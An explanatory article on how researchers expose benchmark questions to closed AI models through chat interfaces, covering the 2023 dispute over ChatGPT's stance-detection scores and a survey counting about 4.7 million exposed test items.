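# How researchers expose benchmark questions to closed AI models by testing them through chat interfaces

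## How a test question typed into a chatbot can become training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, that researchers use to score and compare AI models. The items usually have reference answers. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. HumanEval consists of short programming problems with automatic checks on the code. Developers often quote benchmark scores when they release a model and compare them with the scores of graduates or experts, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026).

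A benchmark score measures ability only if the model has not seen the questions before. Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over a very large body of text, and the model can learn particular questions and answers from that text along with general skills. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare this to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand, so that their scores don't distinguish them. Benchmark makers therefore intend their questions only for evaluation, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the common practice of publishing one set of questions and keeping another private. Test questions still get into training data, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports base models (models before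 the tuning that makes them conversational) that reproduce whole benchmark questions with their reference answers.

The problem is hardest to investigate in closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their weights and training data are not public, and outsiders can use them only through the provider's services. Sainz, Campos and colleagues point out in *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* that these are commercial products whose makers need not follow the protocols scientists use to keep experiments clean. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on their openness and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

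People reach a closed model mainly through a chat interface or an API (application programming interface). The chat interface is the consumer website or app, such as ChatGPT, claude.ai or the Gemini app. The API lets software send prompts to the model, usually under different data terms, and some researchers choose it for that reason. The experiments in *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) ran only through OpenAI's API, and the researchers concluded from OpenAI's documentation that this use could not put their test items into the training data of later models. That conclusion depends on the documentation being accurate.

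Exposure means sending a test item by a route whose terms allow the provider to train on it, whether or not the provider does. Contamination means the item is in a model's training data. A dated record of the conversation, the account's settings and a copy of the terms are enough to establish exposure, but establishing contamination takes evidence that the provider normally holds. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) coined the term "indirect data leaking" for test items that reach a provider through use of the model rather than text collected from the web.

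It also matters whether the researcher sent the question alone or with its reference answer. Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023), in *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, consider questions sent without answers the smaller worry, though they cite earlier work in which text from the same field raised a model's score on a task even without correct answers. Researchers can send answers in the ordinary course of a test, by putting a few solved examples ahead of the question or by giving the model the answer key and asking it to grade a reply. Balloccu and colleagues found papers in which researchers had done each of these.

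### Six links between a conversation and a later score

A test item in a chat window spoils a later score only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone sends the item through the chat interface.
2. The provider keeps the conversation.
3. The terms allow the provider to train on it.
4. The provider selects it for training.
5. Training on it changes how the model answers.
6. Readers take the later score as a measure of ability.

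In an invented case, a pharmacologist writes an exam of 200 questions and publishes none of them. She pastes them one by one into a chat service through a free account, and the model answers 120 correctly. A year later, the provider releases a successor. She gives it the same exam, and it answers 160 correctly.

Outsiders can partly document which questions were sent. If the pharmacologist writes in her paper that she used the website, and gives the dates and the number of questions, readers know what went to the provider and when. But they know only what she reports. She may have tried thirty questions in the chat window before she settled on a method, and Balloccu and colleagues note that papers rarely describe the trial and error that goes into a prompt.

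It is harder to find out whether the provider still has the conversation. A retention period is how long a provider keeps a conversation, which is separate from whether the provider may train on it. The pharmacologist can look up the stated period, but she cannot check the provider's servers. Even if she deletes the chat, she cannot tell whether the provider had already copied it into a training set.

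The terms are public, and outside groups log changes to them, as in Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Where the default allows training on conversations, many services let users opt out through a setting or a request. The pharmacologist never opened her settings, so the default applied to her. A reader of her paper would have to ask her whether she had opted out, because account settings are not public.

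A provider with permission to train on a conversation will not necessarily do so, because it selects internally which conversations to use. According to Aiyappa and colleagues, OpenAI drew a sample for early ChatGPT from a larger collection of prompts that users had submitted, at that time through the API. Such a sample could have left out all 200 questions.

The EU's AI Act gives the public a narrow view of this step. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template with a section on user data (European Commission, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026. The largest providers have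 since filed some. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked "No" for training on interactions with the model itself and "Yes" for interactions with its other products. It added that it may use conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic answered yes to both questions and explained that chats may enter training if users send feedback or otherwise allow it. Both companies describe conversations in consumer products, so they seem to have read the form differently.

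These answers describe whole categories of data, so the pharmacologist could not tell from either one whether her exam was included. Anthropic (2026) also lists user data among the sources for Claude Opus 5.5 in its public model reports, and mentions deduplication and classification as cleaning methods only in general terms. The first filings under a Californian disclosure law were no more specific, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

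Even a provider can misreport what its model was trained on. Anthropic first wrote that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on only the public training set from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and not on the benchmark's other data. In a correction dated 24 November 2025 in the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic said the training data had also included the public test set. The error did not inflate the scores in the corrected card, because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic says it did not train on. Anthropic's account does not involve chat logs. But only the company could make the correction, because outsiders do not have its training records.

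Even if the provider selected the exam for training, it might have no effect on the successor model. If a question runs to about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), the whole exam comes to 30,000 tokens. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion, so the exam would make up at most three billionths of a training set that size. That comparison probably understates the risk, because providers may use conversations in a later stage of training, which uses much less text, chosen more carefully. Balloccu and colleagues think this kind of continued training is very likely, and expect it to give user data more influence than the original web text had.

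Later training can also supply answers that the researcher never sent. According to Aiyappa and colleagues, OpenAI paid annotators to write the reply they would want to see to a submitted prompt, and tuned the model on those replies. Other annotators ranked several machine-written replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, which scored the chatbot's output in a further round of tuning. An annotator who received a pharmacology question might well have written the correct answer, so a question submitted without its answer would have become close to a labelled example. Aiyappa and colleagues raise this as a possibility and have no documented instance of it.

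Only the provider could measure the effect directly, by training the next model with and without the test questions. Outside researchers have to use open models instead. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), for instance, adds 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then 100% of a test set to a code model's training data and compares the scores at each step. Such experiments can show that training on test questions can raise a score, but not what happened in a particular closed model.

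The pharmacologist may publish the successor's 160 correct answers as a gain of 20 percentage points. Either a better model or training on her exam could produce that gain. To help distinguish these, she could write a second exam of 200 new, equally hard questions and give the successor both. For a model that gets 80% right on each, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 16 questions. If the successor answered 160 of the old questions correctly and 125 of the new ones, she would have good reason to suspect contamination, though she still wouldn't know how the old questions got into the training data.

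Sainz and colleagues describe a March 2023 test in which the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. He reported that it solved all ten problems from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to luck. However, Codeforces problems are on the open web, so GPT-4 could have learned the older ones without training on chat logs.

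### How this differs from contamination through the web

Most work on contamination concerns public text. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* lists the usual mechanisms: crawlers collect the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions; developers tune models on collections that contain benchmark-like questions; and some developers add test items on purpose to climb a leaderboard. When the training data is open, researchers can trace the source. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) traces leaks of several programming benchmarks to specific repositories, including, for one benchmark, nine with "leetcode" (a site of coding exercises) in their names. Nobody outside the company can search private chat logs this way. Even where a search is possible, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding an item in the training data does not by itself prove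 that the item affected an answer.

Chat windows can expose test questions that a crawler could never collect because nobody had put them online. The pharmacologist's exam existed only on her own computer until she pasted it into the chat. Angulo and colleagues acknowledge that a private test set keeps its items out of training as long as the set stays isolated, but in this case the tester herself broke that isolation. Balloccu and colleagues counted about 4.7 million items exposed to ChatGPT, including some from datasets their makers had never released. OpenAI may be the only organisation apart from those makers to have a copy.

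Test questions typed into a chat also look different from those on a web page. The researcher may add instructions ("answer with a single letter"), shorten the question, or reword it to see whether the model can still answer. Balloccu and colleagues doubt that a provider could reliably remove such items from its training data. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in their files so that developers could find the tasks and filter them out. But a person who copies one question into a chat window has no reason to copy the canary too. Angulo and colleagues also cite an experiment in which rephrased test items escaped a filter that searched for matching runs of words, and training on them raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

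The instructions may also make the text more useful for training, because they explain how to do the task, while a web page might contain only the question. Balloccu and colleagues argue that training a model further on such material is likely to be much more effective than training it on plain text from the same field. They infer this from experiments on other models, since they could not see how OpenAI trained its own.

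Many researchers try to guarantee fresh questions by writing them after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. This works for the model they are about to test but doesn't protect the next one, because the test itself may give the questions to the provider. The published cutoff can also mislead. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, but the company's EU summary dates some of the model's training data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the release. OpenAI does not specify in the summary whether the late data included conversations. An exam written in May 2026 and pasted into ChatGPT the same month would be newer than the stated cutoff but still fall within the collection period.

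## The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT's scores on judging the stance of tweets

In March 2023, Aiyappa and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in ChatGPT's scores. They checked whether newer versions did better on a set of tweets that another group had used to test ChatGPT about three months earlier. The task was stance detection, which means deciding whether a text is in favour of a given target, such as a politician or a policy, against it, or neither. Political scientists use it to study opinion on social media, where abbreviations, hashtags and spelling errors make the task harder. In one of the test tweets, the writer wants young American women to be able to be proud of the first woman president. The tweet counts as favouring Hillary Clinton, although it doesn't name her.

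Both groups used the same two datasets. SemEval-2016 Task 6, from a research competition, has 4,870 English tweets with stance labels for six targets. Researchers commonly use three of these: Hillary Clinton, the feminist movement and the legalisation of abortion. P-Stance has 21,574 English tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders from the time of the 2020 US election, and both groups used it with only two labels, favour and against. Each dataset has a training portion and a test portion. *Emotion-aware Dual Cross-Attentive Neural Network with Label Fusion for Stance Detection* (2025) lists 295 tweets on Clinton, 285 on the feminist movement and 280 on abortion in SemEval's test portion, a total of 860.

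### The first study

Zhang, Ding and Jing (2022), in *How would Stance Detection Techniques Evolve after the Launch of ChatGPT?*, reported that ChatGPT equalled or beat the best earlier systems on both datasets. OpenAI did not yet offer an API for ChatGPT. For each tweet, the researchers asked ChatGPT to choose whether the attitude towards the target was favour, against or neutral. The test was zero-shot, meaning that ChatGPT saw no solved examples first. The prompts did not include the correct labels, so OpenAI received only the inputs.

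Both groups measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the label "favour", precision is the share of the model's "favour" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of favourable tweets that the model labels "favour". Suppose that out of 100 tweets, 20 favour the target, 60 oppose it and 20 do neither. If a model labels 30 tweets "favour", 15 of them correctly, its precision is 15/30, or 0.50, its recall is 15/20, or 0.75, and its F1 for "favour" is 0.60. If it also labels 50 tweets "against", 44 of them correctly, its F1 for "against" is 0.80.

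The macro-F1 is the plain average of those two figures, 0.70, which these papers would print as 70. The micro-F1 pools the counts for both labels first, which gives the larger group of tweets more weight, and comes to about 74 here. Neither average includes an F1 for "neutral", but a neutral tweet that the model labels "favour" still lowers the model's precision for "favour".

On the three SemEval targets, the best earlier zero-shot system had scored 54.5, 54.6 and 50.9. ChatGPT scored 78.0, 72.6 and 59.3, an average gain of 16.6 points. On P-Stance it also scored slightly higher than systems trained on the dataset's own tweets, though several trained systems still beat it on abortion. Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its answers and took the explanations as a sign that it reasoned about stance.

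### The repeat test

Aiyappa and colleagues used the study as a documented case of researchers giving ChatGPT a known test set at a roughly known time. They understood that OpenAI kept training ChatGPT partly on user input, so versions released after the study were more likely to have learned from its queries. If a later version had learned from them, it should have scored higher on the same tweets. That could have happened only if OpenAI trained on chat messages as well as API prompts, and used those particular conversations within weeks.

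OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and updated it on 15 December, 9 January, 30 January, 9 February and 13 February. The first study appeared on 30 December, so Aiyappa and colleagues assumed it had used one of the first two versions, which they called V1. They did not rerun V1 and took its scores from that study.

For the 30 January version, the researchers entered the 860 SemEval tweets by hand, using the same prompt as the first study. The service accepted only about 40 queries an hour, so this took more than 21 hours, spread over many sittings. By the time they decided to add 2,157 test tweets from P-Stance, the January version was no longer available, so they ran both datasets on the 13 February version of ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription, with an open-source tool that automated the queries. For P-Stance, they left "neutral" out of the choices. ChatGPT's replies were often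 wordy, and they picked out the stance labels by hand.

The table gives the macro-F1 for each target, with the micro-F1 in brackets.

| Target | V1 (late 2022) | 30 January 2023 | 13 February 2023 (Plus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | 78.0 (79.5) | 86.9 (87.8) | 81.9 (82.9) |
| Feminist movement | 72.6 (68.4) | 80.8 (83.2) | 72.0 (75.9) |
| Legalisation of abortion | 59.3 (58.2) | 68.3 (72.4) | 61.7 (65.6) |
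| Donald Trump | 83.2 (82.8) | not tested | 83.1 (83.8) |
| Joe Biden | 82.0 (82.3) | not tested | 82.7 (83.1) |
| Bernie Sanders | 79.4 (79.4) | not tested | 79.6 (79.7) |

On the three SemEval targets, the average macro-F1 was 8.7 points higher than V1's for the January version but only 1.9 points higher for the February version. The gains in average micro-F1 were larger, at 12.5 points for January and 6.1 for February. On P-Stance, the average gain was less than one point on either measure. The February version's macro-F1 was slightly below V1's for two targets, Trump and the feminist movement.

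Aiyappa and colleagues called their analysis illustrative and wrote that it could neither prove nor disprove that test data had leaked or that a leak had affected the scores. They accepted that the newer model might just be better. They also said they had no documented evidence that anyone had submitted the correct labels to ChatGPT and that OpenAI had trained on them. In one passage, however, they wrote that if OpenAI was updating its models with researchers' queries, ChatGPT was likely already contaminated with many test sets.

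"Can We Trust the Evaluation on ChatGPT?" mainly argued that outsiders cannot rule out leakage in a closed model that the provider keeps training. That argument doesn't depend on the scores in the table, although Balloccu and colleagues later cited the comparison in their survey. The paper also asked providers to document possible contamination, let others check the training data for contamination, and build systems that stop test items in user input from contaminating the model.

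### Other explanations for the rise

OpenAI may have improved the model in ways unrelated to the tweets. Aiyappa and colleagues countered that the updates had mainly made ChatGPT more restricted and that people found it less impressive, though they admitted that this observation was largely anecdotal. But a more cautious model could do better on this task. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Chain-of-thought with ChatGPT for Stance Detection on Social Media*, found that ChatGPT leaned towards supporting legal abortion and labelled too many neutral tweets as favourable, which they blamed for its low score on abortion tweets.

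A version that answered "neutral" more readily would make fewer of these mistakes, even if it had never seen the tweets. The same change would hardly affect P-Stance, which has no neutral label, and that would fit the small gains there. This is a conjecture, and P-Stance scores also had less room to rise because they started higher. But the first study had tested ChatGPT on P-Stance too, so leakage by itself doesn't explain why the SemEval scores rose more.

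The way researchers enter the questions can also change the scores. In January, Aiyappa and colleagues put many tweets into a single chat, so the earlier tweets and answers may have influenced the later ones. They noticed shorter replies from ChatGPT as they neared the hourly limit. In February, the automated tool opened a new chat for every tweet. Aiyappa and colleagues cite a study in which this difference had little effect, but that study used a different dataset. The first paper does not describe how its queries were divided between chats.

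The fall in scores between January and February suggests how much such differences could matter. Aiyappa and colleagues understood the February releases to concern speed, capacity and the new subscription, not the model itself. If so, they tested essentially the same model twice, and its average macro-F1 on SemEval still fell by 6.8 points, reversing most of the January rise. They also suggested that the February model might have forgotten earlier material or become more diplomatic, but either would mean that OpenAI had changed the model. Leakage doesn't readily explain the fall, because the January test had sent the same 860 tweets to OpenAI a second time. Aiyappa and colleagues asked about each tweet only once per version, so they could not estimate how much the scores would vary by chance.

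The tweets and their labels had also been public for years. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) lists the SemEval dataset among the resources available to researchers, so V1 may already have learned the answers from the web. This would raise both its score and the later ones. Aiyappa and colleagues raised this possibility because V1 had scored far above earlier zero-shot systems. However, web contamination already in V1 would not explain a further rise in January.

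A model can also score high on these tweets without contamination. Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, tested an open model from Google after finding no evidence of either dataset in its training data. With its best prompts, it scored 84.4 on Trump, 84.3 on Biden and 82.3 on Sanders, higher than either version of ChatGPT in the table. The comparison favors the open model, because these were its best results from 54 combinations of prompt and instruction, while ChatGPT had a single prompt. It also can't explain why ChatGPT's scores changed between versions.

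The V1 scores are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reported two different F1 figures for each target. Aiyappa and colleagues read the definitions of the two figures as equivalent, so they asked for clarification and meanwhile assumed that one was the micro-F1 and the other the macro-F1. The large gains in micro-F1 depend on this assumption. The macro-F1 comparison is somewhat safer, because Zhang and colleagues define one of their figures as the average for "favour" and "against".

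According to a footnote in a revised version of the first paper, the results now come from GPT-3.5-0301, a different release of the model. But eleven of the twelve ChatGPT scores are identical to those that Aiyappa and colleagues had copied from the paper's earlier version, which adds to the doubt. Two different models would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so either most of the tests were not rerun, or the earlier scores already came from a later model than Aiyappa and colleagues assumed. The one score that changed is the macro-F1 for the feminist movement, which dropped from 72.6 to 69.0. Compared with the lower score, the February version of ChatGPT would show a gain of three points instead of a small loss.

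### A comparison that could separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the earlier queries, researchers need matched tweets that nobody has sent to the service. They could collect and label a new set, divide it at random, send one half to the current version of the model and keep the other half private. They would then send both halves to the next release, using a new chat for each tweet. A better model, a more cautious one or a new way of entering the questions should affect both halves about equally. A clearly higher score on the half they had sent before would point to the earlier queries as the cause. They would not need an earlier score for the private half, and getting one would expose those tweets.

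Such a test needs many tweets. With 860 tweets split into two equal halves and a model that gets about 80% right, chance alone can easily produce a five-point difference between the halves. The researchers would probably notice an effect as large as the January rise in macro-F1 but would miss one as small as the February rise.

Aiyappa and colleagues could have run a rougher version of this test in January 2023 by also giving that month's version of ChatGPT a sample of SemEval's training tweets. There are 2,006 of these on the same three targets, and the first study appears to have sent ChatGPT only the test tweets. A clearly better score on the test tweets than on the training tweets would have made the earlier queries a more plausible cause, and similar scores would have favoured the other explanations. The researchers would have had to check that the two sets were equally hard, and they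 could not have known whether other users had already sent some of the training tweets. At 40 queries an hour, another 860 tweets would also have taken at least 21 hours, and OpenAI released its next update ten days after the January version.

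## The survey that counted 4.7 million exposed test items

The dispute over stance detection involved two datasets. Balloccu and colleagues wanted to know how many other datasets researchers had sent to ChatGPT in its first year. They collected the papers that evaluated ChatGPT, identified those that used the website, and added up the items, which came to 4,714,753 from 263 datasets. The number of papers is fairly well documented, but the number of items depends heavily on how they counted a few very large datasets.

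### How they selected the papers

Balloccu and colleagues followed the procedure for a systematic review, which came from medicine. Researchers state their questions, search for all the relevant studies, assess each one and combine the evidence. The team searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, the ACL Anthology (an archive of papers on language technology), the preprint server arXiv and DBLP (an index of computer science papers), as well as the proceedings of the main conferences. The search ran from late November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to early October 2023. They included work from other fields, such as healthcare, psychology and education. They also included preprints, because a question reaches OpenAI whether or not the paper later passes peer review.

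The researchers found 255 papers and set aside 43 that were opinion pieces or contained no evaluation. That left 212 papers, of which 142 were preprints and 70 had passed peer review.

Next they needed a rule for deciding which papers had exposed their data. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed the company to train on conversations in ChatGPT but not on prompts sent through the API, so they counted only the papers whose researchers had used the website. There were 90 of these, or 42% of the 212. (They describe this in one place as 42% of the reviewed papers, but they also write that they reviewed 255, and 90 is only 35% of that.)

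A few groups had started on the website and switched to the API soon after OpenAI opened it to ChatGPT users on 1 March 2023. If these groups hadn't explained which data had gone through the website, Balloccu and colleagues compared successive drafts of their papers to work it out.

The survey counted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together, on the assumption that items sent to one model were available for training the other. Subscribers could use both models on the same website, and OpenAI had confirmed that it used ChatGPT to some extent in creating GPT-4.

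The rule also doesn't account for opt-outs. Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence of any in the surveyed papers, but some researchers may have opted out without mentioning it, so the total may include items that OpenAI had no permission to train on.

### Website use before and after the API

Until the API launched in March 2023, almost anyone who wanted to test ChatGPT had to use the website. The survey includes one February paper that used the API, by a group that reported having early access. Most of the 90 papers date from before the launch, and website use fell quickly afterwards, but papers based on it kept appearing until September. Balloccu and colleagues suggest that some researchers did not know about OpenAI's policy or did not see it as a problem. Many researchers, especially those doing small case studies, reported using the website because it was free.

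Researchers may have switched to the API faster than this timeline suggests, because it uses the dates when the papers first appeared, not when the researchers sent their questions. *Will Affective Computing Emerge from Foundation Models and General AI?* (Amin, Cambria and Schuller, 2023) came out in March but used the ChatGPT version of 30 January. Other papers from the spring and summer may also describe conversations from before the API launch.

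### Unofficial wrappers

For each of the 90 papers, Balloccu and colleagues checked which dataset the researchers had used, which part of it (training, development or test) and how many items. If a paper mentioned no sampling, they assumed the researchers had sent the whole dataset.

Balloccu and colleagues anticipated doubts that researchers could enter so many items through a chat website, and pointed to unofficial wrappers, which are programs that let a script send messages to the chat service. Outside developers wrote many of these soon after ChatGPT's launch. The survey lists revChatGPT, PyChatGPT and ChatGPT-to-API, and many of the surveyed papers mention using such tools. Entering items by hand is much slower, and Aiyappa and colleagues had needed more than 21 hours to enter 860 tweets that way.

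With a wrapper, a researcher can run a script that submits questions from a file and saves the replies. This feels much like using an API, but the messages go through the consumer service, so OpenAI's consumer terms would still apply. Automated queries described in a paper from early 2023 therefore didn't necessarily go through the official API.

Wrappers save typing, but they don't necessarily remove message limits. If OpenAI counted messages by account, a researcher with a very large dataset would still have needed several accounts, many questions in each message, or a lot of time. Balloccu and colleagues describe wrappers as a way around both the typing and the usage limits but don't report how much data anyone sent through one.

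### How the counting rules work

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 questions: 8,000 for training, 1,000 for development (adjusting a method before the final test) and 1,000 for testing. One group reports sending 300 of the test questions through the ChatGPT website, and a second group reports sending 50. ChatGPT then received between 300 and 350 different test questions, depending on how many both groups sent.

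Balloccu and colleagues could not check such overlaps, so they assumed that the largest sample contained the smaller ones. Here they would count 300 questions, or 30% of the test portion. The same rule applies to the SemEval tweets in the stance dispute. The survey includes both papers, and between them the researchers sent the same 860 tweets to ChatGPT three times, but the total counts those tweets only once.

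Suppose a third group writes that it tested ChatGPT on this dataset, without naming the portion or mentioning a sample. The count rises to 10,000. If the third group had sent only 100 questions, ChatGPT would have received at most 450 different ones, and the count would be more than 20 times too high.

Balloccu and colleagues call their treatment of overlaps "optimistic" because it keeps the total down. They got almost the same total when they added all the samples together, since only 18 datasets appeared in several papers in different amounts. The assumption about missing information can raise the total by much more than the treatment of overlaps lowers it.

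Seven papers gave no number of items, so the survey team wrote to the researchers. In the two cases where nobody replied, the team assumed that the researchers had sent the entire portion of the dataset they were using. When a paper didn't name the portion, the team treated the dataset as a single whole, including any training items. They do not report how many papers this affected.

### Which datasets researchers exposed

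The survey sorts the datasets into four classes by the share of each that researchers sent. It measures this share against the portion they used, or against the whole dataset if it treats the dataset as a whole.

| Class | Share sent | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | under 5% | 66 |
| Moderate-low | 5–50% | 47 |
| Moderate-high | 50–95% | 10 |
| High | over 95% | 142 |

Most papers used either a very small sample of a dataset or all of it, which is why few datasets fall in the moderate-high class. A high rating doesn't indicate a dataset's size. QuixBugs, a small collection of short, buggy programs, is in the same class as datasets with hundreds of thousands of items.

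The four classes add up to 265 datasets, two more than the 263 in the survey's headline. Balloccu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but two datasets appear twice in their detailed lists, with the same portion each time. The test portion of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is in the high class under mathematics and in the moderate-high class under question answering. LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about a knowledge base, is in both the low and the high class under question answering. If the larger sample contains the smaller, as they assume elsewhere, each dataset should be counted only once, in the high class, which would leave 65, 47, 9 and 142 datasets, a total of 263. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the detailed lists leave out some datasets that researchers made for their own studies.

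Balloccu and colleagues single out three tasks as the most affected: question answering, with 31 datasets in the high class; natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another), with 15; and natural language generation, with 14. Question answering comes first partly because it has 74 datasets, far more than any other task. In mathematics, 8 of 9 datasets are in the high class, compared with 1 of 12 in machine translation and 1 of 13 in summarisation. Researchers may have tested on samples more often in translation and summarisation because the texts are long or the datasets large.

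The figure for natural language generation also covers a narrower range of tasks than the category's name suggests. Twelve of the 14 entries test whether a model can turn a question into a database query, and many are variants of one benchmark, Spider. One of the surveyed papers is a broad evaluation of ChatGPT on this task, so a single research group may have exposed most of these entries.

Some of the datasets in the high class were well known in their fields. Besides the SemEval tweets, Balloccu and colleagues mention SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and MultiWOZ 2.4, a set of dialogues between customers and a booking assistant. Researchers had sent nearly all of each dataset's test portion.

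### Labelled items and unpublished exams

The total includes both input-only items and labelled ones, which researchers sent with the reference answer. Balloccu and colleagues consider labelled items the worst kind of leak, but they do not report how many there were or how many papers leaked them.

Researchers had also written many tests of their own, often exams in medicine, physics, psychology or law. Other researchers tested ChatGPT's sense of humour, its political and philosophical leanings or its biases. The survey's table of tasks leaves out custom datasets and covers 235 entries, while the severity classes cover 265. This suggests that there were about 30 custom datasets, 26 of them in the high class. The high class probably has so many because someone who writes a short exam for ChatGPT will usually give it all the questions.

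These exams add very little to the total, but the unpublished ones may be the more serious cases, because OpenAI could not have collected them from the web. The detailed lists also include medical questions that are not freely available online, from commercial exam-preparation question banks such as AMBOSS.

### What makes up the total

Datasets that the survey treats as a whole account for about 93.8% of the items, or 4.42 million. Test and development portions account for about 5.6%, or 264,000, and training portions for about 0.6%, or 28,000. Balloccu and colleagues combined test and development items because some papers described their data only as the "test or dev set".

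Treating a dataset as a whole doesn't always mean counting every item in it. Flipkart Product Reviews, for instance, is in this group, but researchers sent less than 5% of it, which puts it in the low class. Some datasets in the larger group, such as QuixBugs and the Test of Understanding in College Economics, exist purely for testing, so the 264,000 items are not the only ones that could distort a benchmark score. But the total does not represent 4.7 million test questions, because researchers normally report scores on the test portion of a dataset, and developers may legitimately use the training portion of a public one.

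A rough calculation also casts doubt on whether researchers could have sent so many items. Across 90 papers, the total averages about 52,000 items per paper. Aiyappa and colleagues met a limit of 40 messages an hour in January 2023. At that rate, with one item per message, each group would have needed 55 days of continuous use. The test and development items average about 2,900 per paper, which would have taken three days. Some groups certainly put several items in a message, and OpenAI's limits changed over the year, but the smaller figure is still much more plausible for people using a website.

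The largest dataset that can be checked is Sentiment140, a collection of about 1.6 million tweets labelled as positive or negative. The survey lists the whole dataset in its high class, so by the survey's definition researchers sent more than 95% of it. If the 4.7 million total includes nearly all of these tweets, they make up about a third of it.

Amin and colleagues, one of the surveyed teams that used Sentiment140, sent ChatGPT 359 tweets from the dataset. They were comparing ChatGPT with smaller models they had trained for three tasks: judging the sentiment of a tweet, detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in a Reddit post, and guessing a speaker's personality from a transcript. The smaller models learned from the datasets' large training portions on the researchers' own machines. ChatGPT received only test items, which the researchers entered by hand, one at a time, starting a new conversation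 every 25 items. They say they used fewer test items than were available because they had to collect the replies manually.

The survey puts all three datasets that Amin and colleagues used in the high class and treats each one as a whole. The table compares the number of items they sent with the size of each dataset. For the last two datasets, the size includes only the items they used for training or testing, so the full datasets may be larger.

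| Dataset | Items sent | Items in the dataset | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140 | 359 | about 1,600,000 | 0.02% |
| Suicide and Depression Dataset | 496 | at least 145,245 | at most 0.3% |
| First Impressions (personality) | 509 | at least 8,509 | at most 6% |

The researchers sent a total of 1,364 items from three datasets containing at least 1.75 million. Based on this paper alone, two of the datasets belong in the low class and the third belongs near the bottom of the moderate-low class. The researchers reported the number of items in a table, and the survey's rule was to use such numbers when a paper supplied them.

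Another group may have sent the rest. At one tweet per message and 40 messages an hour, a single account would need more than four years to send 95% of Sentiment140. A group with a wrapper that put 25 tweets in each message could have finished in about nine weeks. But all three datasets from the paper by Amin and colleagues have the same rating, so it is more likely that the survey counted the full datasets by mistake than that other groups sent nearly all of each one.

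The mistake could also be in the rating alone, not the total. Balloccu and colleagues might have counted 359 tweets correctly but entered them as a complete dataset. The lists in their paper don't settle this, because they give names and classes but not the number of items. The high class also includes entries called DBLP, MAG and YAGO, each marked as a whole dataset. The databases with those names hold many millions of records, too many to fit within the total, so the survey must have counted a smaller set of questions about each one. Sentiment140 could be a similar case.

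If the total includes all three datasets in full, and nobody else sent them, the corrected figure is about 3 million. That could still be too high, because this check covers only one of the 90 papers. The other results are less sensitive to such errors. Moving three datasets out of the "high" class would leave 139 in it, still more than half of the 263. The number of papers that used the website would not change.

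### What the survey could not count

Balloccu and colleagues list several reasons why their record is incomplete. It covers only published work, so it leaves out experiments that never became papers. They may also have missed some of the many papers on ChatGPT, and they could not rule out that researchers had sent more data while revising a preprint. The total also excludes the questions people tried while working out their prompts, which could be a substantial number. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a review of 137 medical papers, found only one that described a prompt-testing stage.

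The survey also misses some exposure through the API because it counts only website use. Before 1 March 2023, OpenAI's policy allowed the company to train on API data too, so researchers who sent test items to GPT-3 through the API before that date exposed them.

Many of the datasets had also been public since before 2021, so ChatGPT's original training data may already have included them. Balloccu and colleagues did not test whether exposure raised any scores, but they write in their introduction that sending data in this way gives the models an unfair advantage. That claim goes further than their evidence, which covers what researchers sent and what OpenAI's policy allowed.

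The maintainers of a public database of contaminated benchmarks made the same distinction. Researchers submit entries to this database with evidence that a test set is in a particular model or training corpus. After the survey appeared at a conference in March 2024, a user called bpHigh offered to add its datasets, in a discussion titled *Should indirect data leakages be included in the Data Contamination Database?* One of the organisers replied that they had discussed the question and decided against it, because OpenAI might or might not have trained on the data it held. He left the discussion open for other views.

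### Website testing since 2023

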